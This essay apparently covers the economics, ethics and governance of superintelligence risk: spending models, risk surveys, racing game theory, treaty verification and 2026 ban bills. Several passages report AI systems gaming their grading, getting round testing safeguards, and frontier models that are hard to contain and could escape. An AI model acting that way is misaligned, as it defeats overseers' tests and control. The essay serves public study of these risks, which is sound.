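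The ratio rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. Under Jones's more cautious formula, which limits how good wealth can make life, the ratio reaches ten after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is best to stop immediately under both formulas.

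Under the cautious formula, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is for an average American today, so wealth alone could not justify a one-off extinction risk above one in seven, or about 14%. Longer life could justify a larger risk, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does. In a talk in July 2025, Jones put the acceptable risk at about 25% if AI also halved death rates.

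So the case for accepting a large risk depends mainly on medicine. That weakens the case for hurrying, because medicine is also the field where limited systems look most practical.

Jones has since written *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), which assumes that companies will build advanced AI. The paper points out that the United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. American officials value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year.

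Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and that spending could remove half of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national output every year on reducing the risk, even with no concern for future generations. Gilson (2026) reports that the best amount averaged slightly more than 8% across ten million simulations with different assumptions. In about a third of them it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending wouldn't work. Nobody knows how far spending would reduce the risk, so Jones had to assume it. But his argument works even for someone who thinks the risk is only 1%, and governments could act on it without first deciding whether to allow superintelligence.

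### Whether machines could be worthy successors

Some people deny that the end of humanity would necessarily be a disaster. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the training methods behind AlphaGo, argues that people will eventually give way to digital minds or to augmented versions of themselves. He reasons that no authority can hold all of humanity to one policy, so researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level. He expects the most intelligent beings to eventually gain the most power, and thinks people could choose to see them as their offspring and take pride in them.

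The moral case is strongest on an impersonal view. If what matters is that the future contains good lives, and machines can have good lives, then a civilisation of flourishing machines might be better than a human one. Someone who thought a takeover had a one in five chance of leading to such a civilisation would count a 50% risk of takeover as roughly a 40% risk of real loss. By the definition used here, the takeover would still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would permanently lose its power over its future. Supporters of succession would say the definition favours humans without justification.

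Sutton's argument about power is about what will happen and doesn't show that it would be good. The orthogonality thesis is also a problem for the hopeful version, since a successor could be brilliant and care only about paperclips. Nobody knows whether machines can feel anything, and if they can't, a future containing only machines might be enormously productive without being good for anyone. On a person-affecting view, the comparison with children fails as well, because children usually outlive their parents without killing them. At most, the case for succession supports a slow transition, accepted by living people, to machines whose values and experiences they had good reason to trust, so it doesn't justify a careless launch.

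### Where the risk estimates come from

The best-known estimates of the risk come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they questioned more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The averages were higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

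The median estimate depended on how the question was worded. It was 5% for AI causing such an outcome in any way, but 10% for such an outcome resulting from people's failure to control AI. The second possibility can't be more likely than the first, which includes it, so the researchers evidently didn't have settled estimates. Only about 15% of those contacted replied, and people who worry about AI may have been either more likely or less likely than others to reply.

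The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which specialists debated the risks with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. They thought an AI system was very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but systems from two companies did so in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt their low estimates of extinction risk, though people who misjudge how soon AI will become capable may still be right about whether it will be dangerous.

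People skilled at building AI may not know the arguments about its dangers. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence.

Some leading researchers are now far more worried than the typical respondent was in these surveys. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it. Forbes Australia reported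 both remarks in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). Their expertise makes the warnings worth taking seriously, but Bostrom's model needs a numerical probability, and "a high risk" doesn't provide one.

Evidence about existing systems is firmer but narrower. In October 2026 METR, the organisation that measures AI time horizons, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, the finding offers no reassurance about superintelligence,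 since companies are working to remove that limit.

Most estimates also don't measure the risk a decision-maker has to weigh, which in Bostrom's model is the risk of launching a particular system on a particular date. A survey respondent who says 5% may be assuming that developers will take precautions, governments will step in, or nobody will build a superintelligence this century. The estimate also affects other priorities. Thorstad points out that if the arguments for catastrophe are as weak as he thinks, poverty, global health and climate change deserve relatively more attention.

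### Deciding without a probability

In the simpler model, the best time to launch depends heavily on the estimated risk of catastrophe. If that risk falls by 10% a year, then on a person-affecting view it is best to launch at once if the initial risk is 5%, and to wait 13 years if it is 75%. On an impersonal view, the waits are 16 and 43 years. An impersonal view therefore favours a long wait at either estimate, but deciding whether to wait on a person-affecting view requires a much better estimate of the risk than anyone has.

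The two decision rules that Dominitz and Manski compared don't use probabilities, but they lead to different choices here too. A person who wants the best worst case won't launch, because the worst result of launching is immediate death and the worst result of not launching is 40 more years of life. A person who wants to minimise their largest possible regret will launch, because they would lose 1,360 years by missing a successful launch and only 40 through a failed one. But this person won't launch if they value the future lives that extinction would also destroy at more than 1,320 years, so the moral disagreement about whose lives count remains even without probabilities.

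Another approach is to put the burden of proof on developers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes its conditions for lifting the ban, which are strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Drug regulators similarly require a company to show that its drug is safe enough before selling it. But regulators know roughly what a good trial looks like, while nobody has yet described a test that would convince most scientists that a superintelligence was controllable. Without such a test, the prohibition could last indefinitely, and people alive now would lose a great deal if Bostrom is right about what a successful launch could do for them.

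Governments could instead limit the risk while development continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested that outside assessors hold each leading company to a limit, such as a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe each month. A company that stayed at that limit for 30 months would have a 26% chance of causing one. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government could enforce such a limit and also promise, to keep a rival from taking the lead, that no stage of development would arrive more than 12 months late.

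In Gan's main scenario, AI development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project. Without new safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them about 17 months. The two promises together allow 30 months, so both can be kept only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

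Gan's proposed policy is to do safety research first and then develop the models at the original pace. Computing power grows in the meantime, so maintaining that pace takes a smaller share of it and leaves more for safety research. The policy needs safety research to be somewhat more productive than the 57% minimum. If it is just productive enough, the policy cuts the total risk from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. This would be a great improvement, although 8% is still far above what the impersonal view would accept in the simpler model. A government could adopt such a policy without knowing the exact risk in advance, but it would need a reliable lower bound on how quickly safety research reduces the monthly danger, and assessors who could measure that danger. Nobody has yet measured the danger or how quickly research reduces it.

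## Who may decide, and whether holding back is possible

A company might not have the right to take an 8% risk of catastrophe on everyone's behalf, even if the risk were worth taking for humanity as a whole. Similarly, a surgeon isn't allowed to operate on an unwilling patient, however good the odds. So people who agree on whether building a superintelligence would be wise can still disagree about who has the right to decide.

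### A risk that everyone would bear

"Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," said Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, in the announcement of its call for a prohibition (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A miner accepts danger in return for wages and can quit, but someone who objects to superintelligence can't move out of its reach, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate.

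Consent would matter even if a superintelligence did exactly what its owner wanted. Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, said in the podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (Clearer Thinking, 2026) that whoever controlled a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. People could survive its launch unharmed but no longer have a say in anything important.

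The usual reply is that refusing to build also imposes deaths on people who didn't choose them. A 1% risk of killing eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, that many people die of all causes in about 16 months. If a superintelligence could save most of them, a woman whose father is dying might fairly ask what right the objectors have to make him wait.

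Her question is a good reason to consider the harm that delay could cause, but it doesn't make the two cases equal. A regulator that refuses to approve an untested drug may let some patients die, but that doesn't entitle the manufacturer to put the drug in the water supply. The objection to imposing a risk weakens as the risk shrinks. If everyone had good reason to think a superintelligence was safe, banning it would be much like withholding a working medicine.

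Consent also can't require everyone's agreement, since one refusal among eight billion would block the project, and infants and future generations can't agree to anything. Societies normally accept shared risks, such as those of nuclear power, through elected governments. Häggström's demand for a solid majority of the world's population is stricter, and no existing institution could ask them.

### What Americans tell pollsters

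The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition: scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in." Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October 2025. The early signatories included Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

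Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description leaves out the second condition, which would let the public turn down a machine that every scientist considered safe.

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which the institute published alongside the statement, reports a poll of 2,000 American adults taken between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first received short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. The poll found that 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development. About 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever do so, and another 5% wanted developers to go "as quickly as possible". The institute's president, Max Tegmark,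 concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But that figure includes nearly a third of the sample who chose neither of these positions, some of whom may have had no opinion.

When asked who should decide how advanced AI is developed, people ranked international scientific organisations first and national government agencies a close second. Scientists can estimate the size of a risk, but they have no special authority on whether other people should bear it.

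Polls in autumn 2026 found similar unease, though the answers depended on the question:

- Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI.
- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that just over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent systems.
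- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.
- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards.
- Eight in ten told AP-NORC, for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), that keeping AI under human control should be a government priority.

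These results are consistent, because someone can want better chatbots and still oppose superintelligence. They are strong evidence that the American public hasn't consented to a race, but much weaker evidence that it would accept the sacrifices a ban requires, since respondents didn't have to give up anything, such as a medical treatment, when they answered. Americans are only about 4% of the people who would bear the risk.

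### Why rivals might build anyway

A developer who would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence may still build one for fear that a rival will. Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to build or hold back. In each pair of numbers, A's result comes first, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

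If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. A does better by building either way, and the same is true for B. So even if neither is greedy or reckless, both build and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

The first table leaves out the chance of a catastrophe that would hit everyone. Suppose that any launch has a 37.5% chance of leaving both developers with nothing. Every expected payoff that involves building then falls by 37.5%, so a lone builder can expect 2.5 instead of 4.

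| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0.63, 2.5 |
| **A builds** | 2.5, 0.63 | 1.25, 1.25 |

Each developer now does best to hold back if the other does, but still does best to build if the other builds, because a developer who holds back alone shares the danger and misses most of the gains. A therefore does better by holding back only if it is at least 56% sure that B will too. With ten developers, any one of whom could spoil the arrangement, each would need to be about 94% sure that each of the others will hold back.

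With these numbers, a developer building alone would prefer restraint only if it thought the risk was above 25%, so the beliefs of the least worried developer matter most. A developer that put the risk at 5% would expect a payoff of 3.8 from building alone and would go ahead, even if everyone else thought the risk was much higher.

Verification can help even when nobody fears a catastrophe. In the first table, suppose inspectors might notice secret work early enough for the other developer to catch up, so that the cheater gets 2 instead of 4. If the chance of discovery is above 50%, cheating brings less than 3 on average and isn't worth trying.

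Much of the argument about China is a disagreement over which table is right. Trump described the first table when he told the United Nations (UN) in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, takes the opposite view. It argues that governments would have little reason to break a ban if they understood that building superintelligence meant death, because "They don't want to die either." This is persuasive if leaders share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of catastrophe, but most don't.

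Trump also said that the United States leads China "by a lot". If so, it could slow down for a while without falling behind, and American companies have a weaker excuse for racing than they suggest. The race is a stronger argument against one country halting indefinitely, because that would eventually use up any lead.

### Treaties and what inspectors could see

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, has proposed two kinds of treaty. The first, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban the development of any AI system that uses more than an agreed amount of computing. Inspectors would only have to measure computing, so the parties wouldn't need to agree on what intelligence is. But the limit would become less effective as AI methods improved. If the computing needed halved each year, a system that needs a thousand times the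 limit today would fit under it in ten years.

His second proposal, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), appeared in Persuasion in June. Under it, the United States would ban superintelligence at home and then work for an international agreement based on "trust but verify". Members would keep anyone on their territory from building superintelligence, and would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders who tried. In September he repeated the call in Time with *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments not to wait for another warning shot.

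Miotti thinks verification is possible because few companies make the necessary equipment and large data centres are hard to hide. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and the American firm NVIDIA designs most of the leading chips. Large data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using public satellite images. He expects these conditions to last only a few years, since better algorithms and smaller chips could make AI development easier to hide.

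A satellite can show that a data centre exists but not what it is computing. Aaron Scher of MIRI proposes an international body to monitor AI, ban large training runs and restrict research. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), he acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website, also makes the treaty's stability depend on verification. The treaty would forbid superintelligence "under present conditions", which leaves open the possibility of allowing it later.

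Senator Bernie Sanders compares the task with the nuclear agreements between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who were also bitter rivals. Those agreements show that enemies can make a deal when both fear the alternative. But inspectors could count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them, whereas a trained model can be copied onto a set of disks. Miotti points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Yet the number of nuclear-armed states has grown from about five to nine since the non-proliferation treaty opened for signature in 1968, and a ban on superintelligence might fail if even one country broke it.

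*First look* (Axios, 2026) describes a less demanding plan, in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would keep improving their systems, but over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Each government would give up less than under a ban and so have less to gain from cheating. The plan would also need inspectors who can measure a system's capabilities, which is harder than checking whether a building contains chips.

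### What exactly a ban would forbid

Two bills put these ideas before legislatures in September 2026. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* in the British parliament. It defines a superintelligence by its power, as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The bill doesn't mention surpassing human intelligence. Anyone who built a superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, even with good intentions, could go to prison for life, and a company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was more.

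The British bill would also restrict the steps toward such a system. Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's skill at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing weapons. Letting AI do AI research largely by itself would be a crime unless a person had approved the aims and methods before each important stage. Some of what the leading companies do now would be legal only if they had genuine approval of this kind.

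In the United States, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need approval before releasing a model. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison and endorsements from employees at leading AI companies, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Cappelletti describes the target as AI that exceeds human ability, but the official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include much of what companies call AGI.

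The definition of intelligence determines which AI systems a law would cover. For example, it would determine whether the law covers a system that is brilliant at hacking but poor at most other tasks, or one that does nearly everything about as well as a typical adult.

| Proposal | The hacker | The all-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's statement: outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | allowed | allowed |
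| US bill: matches or exceeds people broadly, or could disempower humanity | banned only if it could disempower humanity | probably banned |
| UK bill: could overcome the state's authorities | probably banned | probably allowed |
| Miotti's 2023 treaty: uses too much computing | depends on its training | depends on its training |

Critics of a ban are right that the definitions don't agree. Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records an answer in the House of Lords that people still debate what superintelligence means and whether anyone can achieve it. Bourgon, who supports an international agreement, concedes there is no single crisp definition. But a law doesn't need a complete theory of intelligence, just as a speed limit doesn't need a theory of good driving. The British approach seems the most sensible of the four because it addresses the harm people fear and would cover a dangerous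 machine with very uneven abilities. But nobody can be sure a system could defeat an army until it tries, so in practice regulators would rely on the rules about hacking, manipulation and the other precursor skills.

Vague rules can also forbid too much. According to Roll Call, the American bill's list of warning signs includes the ability to deceive people, which today's chatbots arguably have. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that takes the danger seriously, praised Sanders and Casar but wanted "a more measured approach".

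### Jet engines and reluctant guardians

Yann LeCun has compared banning superintelligence with banning jet engines in 1920. Nobody had built one yet, so nobody could have written sensible safety rules, and a ban might have prevented cheap air travel. Engineers later made jets safe by studying real failures. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and designers changed how they built aircraft.

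The comparison with jet airliners is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules too early. It is less convincing about the danger, because the Comet crashes killed the people on board and everyone else could learn from them. The first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct it. LeCun can reply that smaller failures would come first, as the break-ins of 2026 did, but that helps only if companies slow down when they see them. Developers also now know far more about how an advanced AI system might work than engineers in 1920 knew about jet airliners.

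James O'Sullivan, who lectures on technology and culture at University College Cork, objects to the whole conversation about superintelligence, which he calls an "apparatus of power" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025). He argues that companies that warn of an all-powerful machine present themselves as the only people able to protect us from it, which serves their interests by justifying huge investment and little regulation. The talk also, he says, draws attention away from people whom existing systems already harm, such as warehouse workers under constant automated surveillance. He complains that governments have set up bodies to study hypothetical dangers while labour law lags behind.

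Bourgon doubts that the warnings are marketing. A company that wanted investors and no interference would be unlikely to tell regulators that its product might kill everyone, and several of the executives gave such warnings long before they ran these companies. He is probably right that they are sincere. But O'Sullivan's argument doesn't depend on the executives lying, since they can benefit from a belief they sincerely hold.

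O'Sullivan's criticism applies to a company that says it should build superintelligence first because the technology is so dangerous. It hardly applies to people who want nobody to build it, because a ban would take away the role he says the companies are claiming. Legislators could also regulate both workplace surveillance and superintelligence, although their time is limited.

### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

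No major government had agreed to a ban by early December. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government wouldn't support Sobel's bill, though it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual members rarely become law. The American bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

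More governments were willing to demand control in general terms. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway issued a declaration on keeping people in control of AI. The declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to recent systems that had got round testing safeguards. The next day, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for "responsible pacing". Altman and Amodei then told the Security Council that they wanted international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre welcomed the calls in his *Statement* (2026) but wanted enforceable rules, including licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI that improves itself.

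*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and companies met in Paris in November and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings of serious incidents. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to "building" advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available. The signatories promised to build it carefully, but did not agree to wait for consent.

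Trump's position shifted but remained inconsistent. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). A week later he told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme" to control AI. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). Later that month, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

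His administration had nevertheless shown that a government can quickly restrain a company when it wants to. Earlier in the year, Miotti writes, it used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, which forced the company to disable both. It is much harder to restrain every company in every country for years.

Some of the strongest doubts came from inside the companies. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models, which were far more powerful than their public ones, hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic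 said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Anthropic's last point matters for consent as well as safety. Staff at both companies were debating whether to use future models only internally. Doing so would protect customers from a faulty product, but the models could still escape, or speed up the research that produces their successors. The public would also know less about them than about a model on sale, and people can't consent to a risk they haven't been told about.
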